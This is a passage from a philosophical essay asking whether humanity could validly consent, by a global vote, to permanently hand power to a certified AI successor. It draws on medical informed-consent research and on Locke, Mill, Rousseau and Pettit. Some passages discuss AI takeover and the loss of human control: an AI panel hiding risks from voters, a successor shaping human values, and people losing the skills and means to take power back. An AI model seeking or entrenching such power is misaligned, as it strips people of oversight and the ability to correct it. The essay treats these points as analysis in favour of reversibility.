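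Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), argue for this separation with a pair of cases, to which we add invented side effects. A researcher tells a volunteer that an experimental drug can cause headaches and nausea and may have unknown risks. The drug can also damage the liver. In the first case, nobody knows this yet, and the volunteer's consent seems valid. In the second, the researcher knows but doesn't tell him, and his consent seems invalid. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, so a gap in his understanding cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich explain it by arguing that, in hiding the risk, the researcher illegitimately controls the volunteer's decision.

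On their account, the person asking for consent must therefore disclose anything she knows that she has reason to think is relevant to the decision and that she judges the other person would reasonably expect to hear. She must also disclose it in a form he can use. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls his decision just as much as if she had said nothing.

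Faden and Beauchamp could reply that a volunteer who ignores a clear warning about liver damage has hardly decided to run that risk. Millum and Bromwich would agree that he may have decided badly, but would deny that he still has a right not to be given the drug. Their view seems correct when the risks are small, but it is harder to accept when someone stands to lose everything. They deal with such cases by adding a separate duty to help people decide well.

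### What participants in medical trials understand

Medical research offers the best evidence on how much people understand when they consent. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants or, in some cases, their parents or guardians. The groups ranged from 8 to 1,789 people, who completed questionnaires or were interviewed about the trials they had been asked to join. The review excluded studies of patients with cognitive deficits and studies that tried to improve understanding.

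| What participants understood | Pooled share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Participation was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
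| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The trial compared treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| They could name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of these over thirty years. Results varied widely between studies, so the pooled figures are rough averages. Some of the gaps may be due to forgetting, because some studies questioned people months or years after they consented, and people questioned later were less able to name a risk. But multiple-choice questions may have made understanding look better than it was, because people did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words.

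*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a later review with stricter criteria, included only 14 studies, all with published questionnaires that tested what people knew. The share who understood randomization ranged from 10 per cent in one study to 96 per cent in a subgroup of another. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority understood matters such as risks and randomization, but several of their own studies don't fit this. For example, in a study from Botswana with 1,835 participants, about nine in ten understood the risks.

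The review also shows that people are poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study of 105 rheumatology patients, 51.4 per cent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high when tested. A ticked box on a ballot saying that the voter understands the handover would therefore be weak evidence that they do.

### Whether poor understanding voids consent

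If valid consent requires people to understand everything researchers disclose, much medical research violates participants' rights. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska come close to saying this when they call current practice "ethically questionable, if not explicitly flawed". Gutmann Koch (2024) would change the law to fit the high standard by requiring doctors to make sure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

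Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, describes two problems with requiring patients to understand what is disclosed to them. The requirement would imply that malpractice is widespread, and if no feasible reform could get patients to understand, it would also rule out valuable treatment and research. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (Miller and Wertheimer, 2011) objects that the autonomous authorization model keeps people who lack substantial understanding out of research even when they would probably want to join.

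Experts seem torn when they have to apply the high standard to real people. Millum and Bromwich describe a study by Beskow and Weinfurt of consent to biobanks, which store people's samples for research. A panel of experts agreed on which facts people must understand to give valid consent. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants still did not understand at least one of these facts after reviewing the information and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30 per cent of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who did not understand them.

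The experts' reluctance suggests that the standard is too high, at least for biobanks. But their reluctance may also depend on features of medical research that the handover lacks. Donating a blood sample carries little risk. Millum and Bromwich also cite Gopal Sreenivasan's argument that when independent reviewers have properly assessed a trial and found a favourable balance of risks and direct benefits, joining it is in the participants' clinical interests, so their ignorance matters less. Those reviewers can read the protocol and the earlier results. In the test case, nobody outside the panel can do the equivalent, so a standard that suits a biobank may be too low for a handover.

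### Four layers of understanding

We can divide what a voter might understand about the handover into four layers:

1. Someone is asking for her consent, and she may refuse.
2. The transfer would give the successor certain powers over her and everyone else, permanently.
3. The transfer has risks, and there are alternatives to it.
4. The certificate is true for certain reasons.

All three accounts require the first layer, and any ordinary adult can understand it, though a voter could still fail to. If she believes AI systems will take over however she votes, she may vote yes as the child submits to the principal, without authorizing anything. Similarly, about a quarter of participants in the studies Tam and colleagues reviewed did not understand that taking part was voluntary.

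The second layer is also achievable, since voters can understand the words "permanent power to decide humanity's future" without any technical knowledge. But they may understand them too narrowly. Millum and Bromwich imagine a nurse who takes two pints of blood and says, "But you agreed I could draw blood!" She has misused the permission, because in a doctor's office people take those words to mean a small sample. Similarly, if voters took the ballot to mean that the successor would run the economy and keep the peace, the successor could not later claim that they had agreed to let it phase out the human species. The ballot would need to state the most extreme things the successor could do.

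The accounts disagree about the third layer. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, voters must understand the risks and alternatives that would affect their decision. On Millum and Bromwich's, someone must disclose them in usable form, but voters can ignore them and still give valid consent. The choice between these accounts could decide whether the vote succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the seventy per cent who voted yes understood the handover about as well as trial participants understand their trials. Then about 52 per cent of all voters would have voted yes knowing that they were free to refuse (0.70 × 0.747), about 47 per cent would have voted yes understanding the risks (0.70 × 0.670), and about 38 per cent would have voted yes and been able to name at least one risk (0.70 × 0.549). The yes votes would therefore fall short of a majority of all voters if they counted only when the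 voter understood the risks.

The panel may also know of risks that it cannot explain to any human. This case falls between Millum and Bromwich's two drug trials, because someone knows about the risk but is not choosing to hide it. Their account seems to imply that the consent could still be valid, since the panel would not be controlling the voters by leaving out what it could not explain. But the panel would have to explain everything it could, including how likely and how bad the harm would be, even if it couldn't explain the cause. Voters would also have trouble telling whether the panel was unable to explain a risk or unwilling to.

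If human officials run the vote, the duty to disclose has to cover the panel as well, because the panel could control the vote by deciding what to tell the officials. The officials may know no more than the voters do, and they could honestly disclose everything they knew while the panel kept an important risk from them.

Even if voters can validly consent without understanding the risks, it may be wrong to proceed. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who has epilepsy and is considering an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while his doctor explains the procedure, and he barely skims the form. If the doctor explained things properly and Billy knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something in his brain, his consent may be valid. But they think it could still be wrong to enrol him, because researchers have a separate duty to help people make good decisions,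 and this duty grows stricter as the stakes rise. For a permanent handover, the duty would be about as strict as possible. Whoever ran the vote would need to test whether voters understood the risks and the alternatives, such as a reversible handover or a delay, and keep explaining if they did not.

None of the three accounts clearly requires the fourth layer. Patients rarely understand why a drug works or how statisticians know that it does, and none of the items that Tam and colleagues pooled measures such knowledge. The Declaration of Helsinki, which sets ethical standards for medical research, requires researchers to inform people about a study's aims, methods, funding, conflicts of interest, benefits and risks, but not to teach them enough science to judge whether the study's premises are sound. Faden and Beauchamp's account does not clearly require the fourth layer either, even though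 the truth of the certificate is the voters' main reason for their choice, because a voter can understand and believe the claim that the successor is conscious without knowing how anyone proved it.

So the voters' inability to follow the panel's reasoning does not invalidate their consent, as long as that reasoning belongs only to the *grounds* of consent, meaning the evidence and arguments for agreeing. They must still understand the *object* of consent, meaning what they are agreeing to.

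### Whether the certificate describes what people agree to

The certificate may cover what voters are consenting to, and not only their grounds for consenting. A patient can know that she is swallowing a pill without knowing why it works. But "conscious" and "holds values that humanity would endorse" seem to describe what would receive power. If voters can't tell whether these descriptions are true, perhaps they don't know what they are agreeing to.

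Whether voters' consent is valid depends largely on how we interpret the question on the ballot. Compare a person who agrees to buy "the painting on that wall", because she believes it is a Vermeer, with a person who agrees to buy "a Vermeer". If the painting turns out to be by somebody else, only the first buyer got what she agreed to buy, though her reason for wanting it was mistaken. Voters might likewise agree to give power to a particular system because it was certified, or agree to give power to a conscious system with good values. I think most would mean the second. If they discovered that the successor felt nothing and cared nothing for them, few would accept that they had agreed to it.

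But neither buyer has to be able to authenticate a Vermeer. If she knows what a Vermeer is and the painting is genuine, she gets what she agreed to buy. In the test case, the certificate is true, so the voters who agreed to a conscious successor with good values would get one. They could consent without being able to check that description, but not without understanding it.

If people consent only to a conscious successor with good values, their consent covers the actual successor only if it has these qualities. Nobody could confirm that it does without relying on the AI panel, so voters would depend on the panel to learn both whether the handover was wise and whether they had consented to it.

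The objection is stronger if the panel and the voters mean different things by the same words. Millum and Bromwich give the example of Vincent, who agrees to let his doctor put a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the slim needle used for blood tests, but she has in mind a much larger "gun needle". If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, his consent covers the gun needle, even if he has never seen one and it shocks him. If he took it to mean only the slim kind and she meant any medical needle, he has permitted only the slim one. If he meant only the slim kind and she meant only the gun needle, they have failed to communicate, and he has not consented to either.

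Suppose voters take "conscious" to mean that the successor can feel something, and the panel means that it has a particular kind of feeling that no human has. The voters' consent covers this successor, just as Vincent's could cover a needle he had never imagined. But if voters take the word to mean that the successor can feel joy and suffering, and the panel means that it has any experience at all, the voters have consented only to a successor that can feel joy and suffering. If the panel's concept overlaps with no human idea of consciousness, the voters have not consented to the successor at all, even if the certificate is true in the panel's sense.

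Voters may also not know what the panel means by "values that humanity would endorse on reflection", since people could still disagree after reflecting. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to represent it. An opinion poll takes a small representative sample to stand for everyone, while some online platforms look for "bridging" statements that people who otherwise disagree all support. Suppose that 60 per cent of people on reflection would favour genetic enhancement of children, and that nearly all of them belong to the same political camp. A panel that followed the majority might certify a successor that promoted enhancement, while a panel that looked for bridging statements might reject it. Either panel could say it had found the values humanity would endorse. Revel and Pénigaud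 want designers to make such choices intelligible, so that people can assess them and, where relevant, consent to them.

The objection therefore fails if the panel can explain what it certified without explaining how it knows. For instance, the panel could say which procedure it used to identify humanity's values, and how the successor would act if a country voted to leave its rule, or if most people wanted something that would badly harm a minority. Voters could understand these answers even if they could not follow the proof that the answers were true. If an honest panel could not answer such questions, the objection would succeed, because people would be asked to approve something they could not identify.

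### People who choose not to know

Some patients do not want the details and tell the doctor to do whatever she thinks best. Many people see nothing wrong with this. In a survey that Faden and Beauchamp mention, one of the most popular explanations of "informed consent" among members of the American public was that patients let the doctor do whatever is necessary or best. Faden and Beauchamp reject this as a definition, but they accept that a patient can occasionally authorize her doctor to make all her medical decisions. So even on their demanding account, a person can knowingly hand over choices that she will never examine.

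A voter could similarly say, "I know I can't follow the panel's reasoning, and I'm happy to go ahead anyway." Her decision might be fully autonomous if she understood how much power she was giving away. This is the best argument that valid consent is possible in the test case.

But the medical comparison has limits, because a patient who waives information usually turns down something she could have had. Vincent's doctor offered to show him the needle, and he chose not to look. A patient can also change her mind and ask questions, or send her sister to ask them. Nobody can give the voter an explanation, so she can only choose whether to go ahead without one. That choice can still be valid, as it is when people join a trial of a drug whose risks nobody knows. But the vote's organisers cannot treat her silence as evidence that the reasons would have satisfied her. She also waives only her own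 claim to know more, not anyone else's.

### Choices whose outcome nobody can imagine

Voters might understand every word on the ballot and still have no idea what life under the successor would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls choices of this kind transformative. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. People cannot know what such an experience is like until they have had it, and it may change what they care about. They therefore can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking which they would prefer.

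Millum and Bromwich's account implies that this sort of ignorance does not invalidate consent. In their example, Ezra agrees to have sex for the first time without knowing what it will feel like, and afterwards he is underwhelmed. His consent was valid because he understood how and where his partner would touch him. If valid consent required knowing what sex is like, nobody could consent to it for the first time. Voters likewise do not need to know how it would feel to live under the successor, as long as they know what it would have the power to do.

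Unimaginable outcomes do make it harder to choose well. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023) describes helping patients choose the option that best fits their values as a secondary function of informed consent. That is difficult when a treatment may cause experiences they cannot picture. A patient considering psychedelic therapy can at least talk to people who have tried it, and prospective parents can talk to parents. No human has lived under a successor, so voters would have only the panel's description of what it was like. Unlike Ezra, they also cannot stop at any time.

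Paul's point that an experience can change what people care about raises a different problem. Parents often say they cannot imagine life without their children, even if they had doubts beforehand, and people might become just as attached to life under the successor. The successor might also influence their values, for example by running the schools. Suppose that fifty years later almost everyone is glad the handover happened. Their gladness might show that it went well, but it would not make the original vote valid if voters had misunderstood what they were agreeing to. If their gladness counted as consent at all, it would be consent to an arrangement they could no longer refuse.

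## Who could consent for humanity, and whether a permanent transfer is theirs to make

Even a voter who understands the handover perfectly can consent only for herself. The philosopher A. John Simmons defined consent in 1976 as giving someone else a right over matters that are normally one's own alone to decide, according to the web notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. But people who vote yes in the test case also give the successor power over the people who vote no and many who have no vote.

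### Who the vote leaves out

The United Nations projects that about 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, about 2.4 billion of them under 18. If all 5.9 billion adults voted on a permanent transfer, with about 4.1 billion saying yes and 1.8 billion saying no, the yes voters would be just under half of everyone alive, counting the children who had no vote. If only six in ten adults voted and the same share said yes, the yes voters would be about 30 per cent of everyone alive.

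At roughly 130 million births a year, people born after the vote would also outnumber the yes voters in about 32 years.

The electorate may also be too narrow because it includes only humans. If the certificate is true, at least one AI system is conscious, and others may have an interest in the result. Bentham's Bulldog uses the interests of digital minds to argue for a handover. But if everyone affected should have a say, a human electorate has no more right to choose a permanent ruler for digital minds than for the 1.8 billion people who voted no.

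### How a majority can bind everyone

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic account of how a majority gets power over a minority. Locke argues that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under political power without his own consent. Any number of people may agree to form a community, because this "injures not the freedom of the rest", who stay as they were. To act, the community must move in one direction, as a body does, and the greater force that moves it is the majority. Anyone who joins therefore agrees to accept majority decisions, since joining would change nothing if he were still free to ignore them.

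Locke thought it was next to impossible to get everyone's agreement to each decision, because illness and business keep some people away from any assembly and those who attend disagree.

On this account, a majority can overrule dissenters only because everyone, including the dissenters, agreed to join the group. The 1.8 billion people who vote no have made no such agreement with the rest of humanity. A Kenyan who accepts the results of Kenyan elections hasn't agreed to let a worldwide majority choose a ruler for Kenya.

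The blog post *John Locke's Argument for Majority Rule* notes that Locke's main argument shows only that some procedure must bind everyone, which need not be majority rule. The post suggests that people fall back on majority rule when they regard each other as equals. Locke allows a community to agree to require a larger majority. A vote of seventy per cent would satisfy a two-thirds rule but not a three-quarters rule, and humanity has never agreed to either. If people voted on which rule to use, they would need another rule to decide that vote.

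Locke also limits what a majority can do. Members give it the power it needs to serve the purposes they united for, which he describes as comfortable, safe and peaceable living and the secure enjoyment of their property. A majority could plausibly use that power to put an AI system in charge of flood defences. It is much less plausible that people who united for their own safety also let the majority decide whether humanity should have a successor.

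Locke's starting point suggests another kind of handover, in which the 4.1 billion could put their own affairs under the successor and leave everyone else as they were. This would be hard to arrange, since the others would depend on the restraint of a far more powerful neighbour. But it would avoid the claim that some people can give away other people's freedom.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, argues that people give express consent to a political society chiefly by seeking to vote. A defender of Locke might therefore reply that people who vote on a handover have agreed to accept the result. This is fairly plausible in a country where a citizen votes for decades, winning some elections and losing others, but less plausible for a single worldwide ballot after which there is nothing left to vote on. It would also put opponents in an absurd position, because they could avoid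 being bound only by not voting, which would make a yes result more likely.

### Tacit consent and the use of AI products

Locke thought that people who had never expressly joined a community still tacitly consent to obey a country's laws while they are there, whether they own land, lodge for a week or merely travel on its roads. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, calls continued residence a particularly feeble candidate for consent. Many people have few good alternatives to staying in their own state, and nobody has a real alternative to living in some state.

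Locke allowed anyone who had given only tacit consent to leave and join another commonwealth or start one on empty land. If the successor controlled humanity's whole future, there would be no other commonwealth to join. Davis treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone really has consented, which evidence can rebut. On that view, voting no would rebut the presumption.

The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024), in the *Objection 1* section of a Vox piece, rejects the claim that the public has consented to what AI companies are doing by using their products. She argues that consent normally means informed consent, and that much of the public doesn't know the downsides of these systems, such as their energy use. People may also feel that they have to use a technology. Samuel says she would not be on the social media platform X if it did not seem important for her job. And even if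 using a chatbot to write a grocery list counted as consent to that chatbot, it would not be consent to the larger project of building AI that surpasses humans, or to living under such AI.

ChatGPT's users are also too few to consent for humanity. According to Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. Even if all of them had consented to a handover, about seven in eight people worldwide would not have.

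Lazar gives two reasons to doubt that accepting terms and conditions can give technology companies authority over people. A person who shares her data enables a company to draw conclusions about people who never agreed to share theirs, and she has no authority to accept the resulting burdens on their behalf. Consent also gives companies authority only if people have a reasonable alternative, and opting out of the digital world requires too much sacrifice to be one.

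The first of these limits applies to the handover, since the yes voters would be accepting its risks for everyone else. The second needs a qualification. A patient with a burst appendix has no reasonable alternative to surgery, but her consent still counts. It seems to matter who is responsible for the lack of alternatives. The surgeon did not cause the appendicitis. But a man who pushes someone into a river and then sells her a rope is responsible for her need of it, and so is a company that builds a dangerous AI system and then offers a successor system as the only protection.

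### What people would agree to on reflection

According to the certificate, the successor holds values humanity would endorse on reflection, which seems to be another kind of consent. Perhaps everyone who voted no would have voted yes after reflection.

Simmons distinguishes two claims about hypothetical consent. One is that a person as she actually is would have agreed if asked. Simmons rejects this for much the same reason that you could object if a friend took your car without asking, even if the friend correctly predicted that you would lend it. The other is that an idealized, perhaps perfectly rational, version of the person would have agreed. Simmons thinks this is not really a consent theory. Ideal people would consent because they recognise a government's good qualities, so those qualities justify its authority, and the consent of actual people plays no part. Hampton, a philosopher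 who criticises the use of hypothetical consent by John Rawls and others, similarly suggests that it implies a "Platonic conception of political authority", after Plato's proposal that specially wise and virtuous philosophers should rule.

If Simmons and Hampton are right, this part of the certificate restates the argument from accuracy in terms of consent. It also faces what Simmons calls the particularity problem. Even if people have a general duty to support just institutions, that duty would give them as much reason to support a just government in Sweden as one at home. Likewise, the successor's good values would not explain why people owed obedience to this successor rather than to another AI system with equally good values or to a decent human government.

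The benefits that people later received from the successor would not give it the missing right either. Suppose it cured cancer, and the people who had voted no accepted the cure. They might owe it something in return. But Simmons points out that a government claims the right to decide what its subjects owe it, and providing a benefit doesn't give a benefactor that right.

### Children and people not yet born

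Parents make some irreversible decisions for their children, so adults might be able to agree to the handover on behalf of the world's 2.4 billion children. But Locke thinks that a father's authority ends when his child reaches the age of discretion, and that he cannot "by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", because a grown son is as free as the father was. Parents may agree to an irreversible operation if a child needs it now, but if it can wait until she is old enough to choose, they have a strong reason to wait. Many handovers could wait too, unless they had to happen immediately to save the children's lives.

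Locke's rule also covers people not yet born. He adds that because members of a political community come of age one at a time, people overlook how often it needs new consent. A permanent handover would stop this process, since a child who turned 18 the day after the vote would have nothing to consent to or refuse.

A permanent handover would take away later generations' ability to decide how to respond to it. Every generation makes irreversible choices for those that follow, such as driving species to extinction, producing nuclear waste and building cities on fertile land. These choices can be seriously unfair, but later generations can still decide how to respond to them. Voting against the handover also affects later generations, because it delays any benefits the successor would bring, but they could still hold another vote and approve it.

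Future people could object to the handover even if it did not harm them. It would change who met whom and when they had children, so a person born fifty years later might never have existed without it. If her life is good, it is hard to say that the vote made her worse off. But the same is true of a well-treated slave's child who owes his existence to the sale that brought his parents together, and that does not give the owner a right to keep him.

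If the successor phased out humanity, there would eventually be no future humans to complain. The children alive at the time of the vote would still have a complaint, since they would lose any say in whether their species continued.

### Legal standards for a permanent change

International law has a standard for peoples who give up a separate political existence. The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation exists* (1960), approved in Resolution 1541, allow a colonial power to stop reporting to the United Nations about a territory once the territory has full self-government. One way for a territory to achieve this is to integrate with an independent state.

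Principle IX sets the conditions for integration. The territory must already have reached an advanced stage of self-government, with free political institutions, so that its people can make a responsible choice. They must choose freely, "with full knowledge of the change in their status", through an informed, democratic and impartial process open to all adults. The United Nations can supervise the process if it considers this necessary.

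The voters in the test case might meet the knowledge condition, because it requires them to know how their status would change, which is part of what they consent to rather than their grounds for consenting. The condition about free institutions is harder to meet, since many of the world's people do not live under them.

The other principles pose a larger difficulty. Under Principle VIII, people who integrate with another state must have complete equality with its existing citizens, including equal opportunities to take part at every level of government. Under Principle VII, a territory can instead choose free association with an independent state, and its people keep the freedom to change its status later by democratic means. Under the handover, people would have neither an equal share in government nor the freedom to change their status later.

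In 1998, the Supreme Court of Canada advised the federal government that Quebec had no right under the Canadian constitution or international law to secede unilaterally. But it held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted for secession on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate, and the negotiators would have to respect democracy, federalism, the rule of law and the rights of minorities. The court left politicians to decide what counted as a clear majority.

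On this model, seventy per cent might well be a clear majority, but the vote would only open negotiations about the handover. The 1.8 billion opponents could ask for territory outside the successor's control, or for a right to leave later. The Canadian case is also easier than a handover because an independent Quebec would still govern itself and could later ask to rejoin Canada.

### If no government has valid consent

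These objections may seem to count against ordinary governments too. Nobody asked most citizens whether they wanted a government, and Simmons himself concludes that few if any existing states have legitimate authority over their citizens. He thinks we should decide case by case whether to obey them, and does not infer that people should overthrow them. Many philosophers reject his conclusion, but the entry *Political Obligation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they are no closer to agreeing on a solution than Hobbes and Locke were in the seventeenth century. If ordinary governments can do without everyone's consent, perhaps the successor could too.

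People can do something about an ordinary government they never agreed to. Those who lost the last election can try to win the next one. Children get a vote when they grow up, dissenters can sometimes emigrate, and a country can rewrite its constitution. These remedies make the lack of consent easier to accept, though they don't amount to consent. A permanent handover would take them all away, so its defenders would need to show that people can give them up forever.

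### Whether people can give away their freedom for good

Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people can permanently give a sovereign authority over them. They escape a war of all against all by agreeing with one another to authorize the sovereign. The sovereign promises them nothing, so it cannot break the agreement, and they may not replace it without its permission. Hobbes holds that anyone who joined the assembly tacitly agreed to accept the majority's choice, even if they voted against it, and that anyone who stayed out remains in the state of war. But even Hobbes thinks that subjects keep the right to defend their own lives and owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

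In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, but he adds that a person may choose some things for himself that nobody may choose for another. In *Consent Theory for Libertarians* (2005), Simmons argues that libertarians such as Nozick should base a state's legitimacy on people's actual consent. A libertarian who agreed could let 4.1 billion people put themselves under the successor's rule forever and still object to its ruling anyone else.

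Locke argues in an earlier chapter of the *Second Treatise* that a person can't put even his own life under someone else's absolute power. He reasons that nobody can give away more power than he has, and that nobody has a right to destroy himself. This rests on his belief that people belong to God, and a reader who doesn't share that belief can reject the argument.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives a secular argument against selling oneself into slavery. We let people make their own choices, even bad ones, because we value their liberty. A person who sells himself gives up all future liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free".

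Nozick's defenders can reply that many choices rule out later ones. A woman who donates a kidney can't get it back, and a soldier who volunteers for a fatal mission loses every later choice. Mill's argument therefore has to be about more than lost options. Neither the donor nor the soldier puts someone else in charge of any remaining choices, whereas the slave lives on while someone else decides for him. A permanent handover would be more like slavery in this respect, however kindly the successor behaved.

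In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau applies a similar thought to whole peoples, arguing that a people can transfer its power but not its will to a government. It can approve of what a ruler wants today, but it cannot promise to want whatever the ruler wants tomorrow, and if it simply promises to obey, it stops being a people that governs itself. Rousseau adds that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. He concludes that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, in which case it would no longer be arbitrary.

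Locke thinks that anyone who expressly joins a commonwealth is permanently bound to it unless its government dissolves or some public act releases him. But he also thinks that the people can remove a legislature that betrays their trust, so a community cannot bind itself permanently to a ruler regardless of what that ruler does.

Locke supports this with a history of early kings. People first gave power to one man because they trusted his "honesty and prudence", and set few express limits on it because they had never experienced tyranny. Later kings used the same power for themselves, and people had to look for ways to restrain them. This history shows why people who have never lived under a certain kind of ruler are poorly placed to decide they will never need a way to remove it. It does not show that a good AI successor would go bad, since a king dies and his heir may be worse, while the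 AI might keep the same values forever.

### Permanence and ignorance

The objections from Mill, Rousseau and the children depend on the transfer being permanent, so better explanations from the panel would not answer them. Suppose that nobody can follow the certificate, but people can take power back from the successor at any time. Mill's argument no longer applies, because the voters have not given up the future use of their liberty. Rousseau's objection loses most of its force, because a people that can withdraw its approval hasn't simply promised to obey. If instead the transfer is permanent but every voter can follow the panel's proof, Mill and Rousseau would still object, and so would the children.

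Locke's argument about absolute power doesn't depend on whether the transfer is permanent or whether people understand the ruler. He would reject even a temporary grant of unlimited power over life and death to a ruler whom everyone understood.

Mill makes another argument in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), about contracts that bind people forever. He thinks we can presume that a person is the best judge of her own interests only when her judgment comes from experience, and that this presumption fails when she decides before she has any experience and cannot change her mind after experience proves her wrong. The voters in the test case are in this position. Understanding the proof would give them some substitute for experience, and being able to revoke the transfer would let them learn from experience itself. Because they can do neither, their choice is much harder to defend than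 a permanent choice they understood or a reversible one they did not understand.

### Living by the successor's leave

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, people would lose something that matters even if the successor treated them well. He argues that freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices unless you control how they use it. He gives the example of Nora and her husband Torvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes, but nineteenth-century law allows him to forbid whatever he chooses. On Pettit's view, Nora is unfree because she depends on Torvald's permission, even if he never forbids anything.

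The people in the test case would have the same relationship to the successor. Its good values would make it very unlikely to mistreat them, but those values would be their only protection.

Lazar doesn't accept Pettit's account. He thinks of liberty as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it. He argues that nobody could eliminate the mere possibility of interference, and that trying to would be undesirable. On his account, a successor with reliably good values would pose little threat to anyone's liberty. This seems right if only liberty is at stake, since we don't usually call a person unfree because people around her on the street could attack her. But Lazar's objections about equality and self-government remain. He thinks authorization can answer them because it puts the ruler under people's effective control. This works only if people can withdraw their authorization,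 so he and Pettit both have reason to object to a permanent transfer.

Pettit's account does not require people to be able to interrupt every decision. He imagines someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he asks for it at midnight and she refuses, she interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions and he can change them. People could similarly require a year's notice and two votes before they took power back from the successor, to guard against panic.

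### What it takes to be able to take power back

A right to revoke the handover would be worth little if people could not use it. They would first have to notice that something was wrong, which would be difficult if all their information came from the successor. They would then have to organise a vote without its help, and the successor would have to give up its power if it lost. If only its values made it do so, people would still depend on its goodwill. They would have real control only if they kept something the successor could not override, such as physical control over the computers it ran on, and even that might fail against a much more capable system.

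People would also have to be able to run things again. Suppose the last people to manage power grids without AI were spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 on the day of the transfer, and retired at 65. Half of them would have retired after twenty years and all of them after forty, and by then nobody of working age would have done the job. The same would happen to judges, diplomats and central bankers.

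People who only reviewed the successor's decisions could lose their own skills, because approving plans gives no practice in making them. They might become worse reviewers too, since people learn to judge difficult work partly by doing it. If the handover went well, nothing would force people to find out what they could no longer do, and training thousands of human officials whom nobody needed would look like a waste of money.

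This could undermine consent years after a valid vote. Lazar points out that permission has to be current, because a person who has given it can withdraw it. If people could dismiss the successor only by accepting blackouts and famine, their failure to dismiss it would no longer show that they agreed to its rule. They would be like Simmons's resident, who stays in a country because he has nowhere else to go. To remain able to withdraw their consent, people would have to keep the consequences of withdrawal bearable, perhaps by running some cities or some branches of government without the successor.

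### Proposals for a reversible handover

Some supporters of a handover accept part of this, as Bentham's Bulldog does with his idea of a constitutional convention. Another idea in the 2026 discussions is a "handback", in which AI systems take charge during a dangerous period while people keep their institutions in place, and then return decisions to them. A handback would not meet Pettit's standard if it depended on the AI systems choosing to return power.

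Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it considers giving them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid taking that step now wherever possible. This counts against holding the test-case vote soon. It does not settle whether humanity could ever make such a grant, because Anthropic's position concerns what would be wise at present, and the company can change its policy.

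The case for making a transfer permanent is that people may misuse a right to revoke it. Summarising its interview with Bentham's Bulldog, Forethought asks whether humans should be able to take back control or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses had his sailors do to him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A demagogue might persuade people to dismiss a good successor, or a small group might use the dismissal process to seize power. If the successor is good, there is some risk of a terrible mistake every year that people can remove it. With a 1 per cent chance of wrongful dismissal each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100).

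That is a serious drawback, but the story of Ulysses only weakly supports a permanent handover. He bound only himself, against a danger he knew about in advance, and his sailors untied him after one short passage. A notice period or a requirement for repeated votes would similarly protect people from a sudden loss of judgment. People might also be able to reverse a wrongful dismissal by reinstating the successor, unless somebody had destroyed it or seized power in the meantime.

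### Whether a revocable handover is still a succession

On the day of the transfer, a revocable handover amounts to refusing succession, if succession means that people give up all power to take back control of the future. People can still dismiss the successor, which makes it their employee. Anyone who accepts only immediate and permanent succession will have to reject a revocable handover.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the successor's own freedom. The successor is certified as conscious, and if domination is wrong, it may be wrong for humans to hold permanent and uncontrolled power over a conscious being, just as it would be wrong for that being to hold such power over them. But voters can remove a prime minister without gaining the right to kill her or decide where she lives. People could likewise keep the power to remove the successor from office while giving it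 secure rights against deletion, alteration and forced labour. Control over the computers it ran on would need similar limits, so that people could cut the successor off from the systems it governed with but could not erase it.

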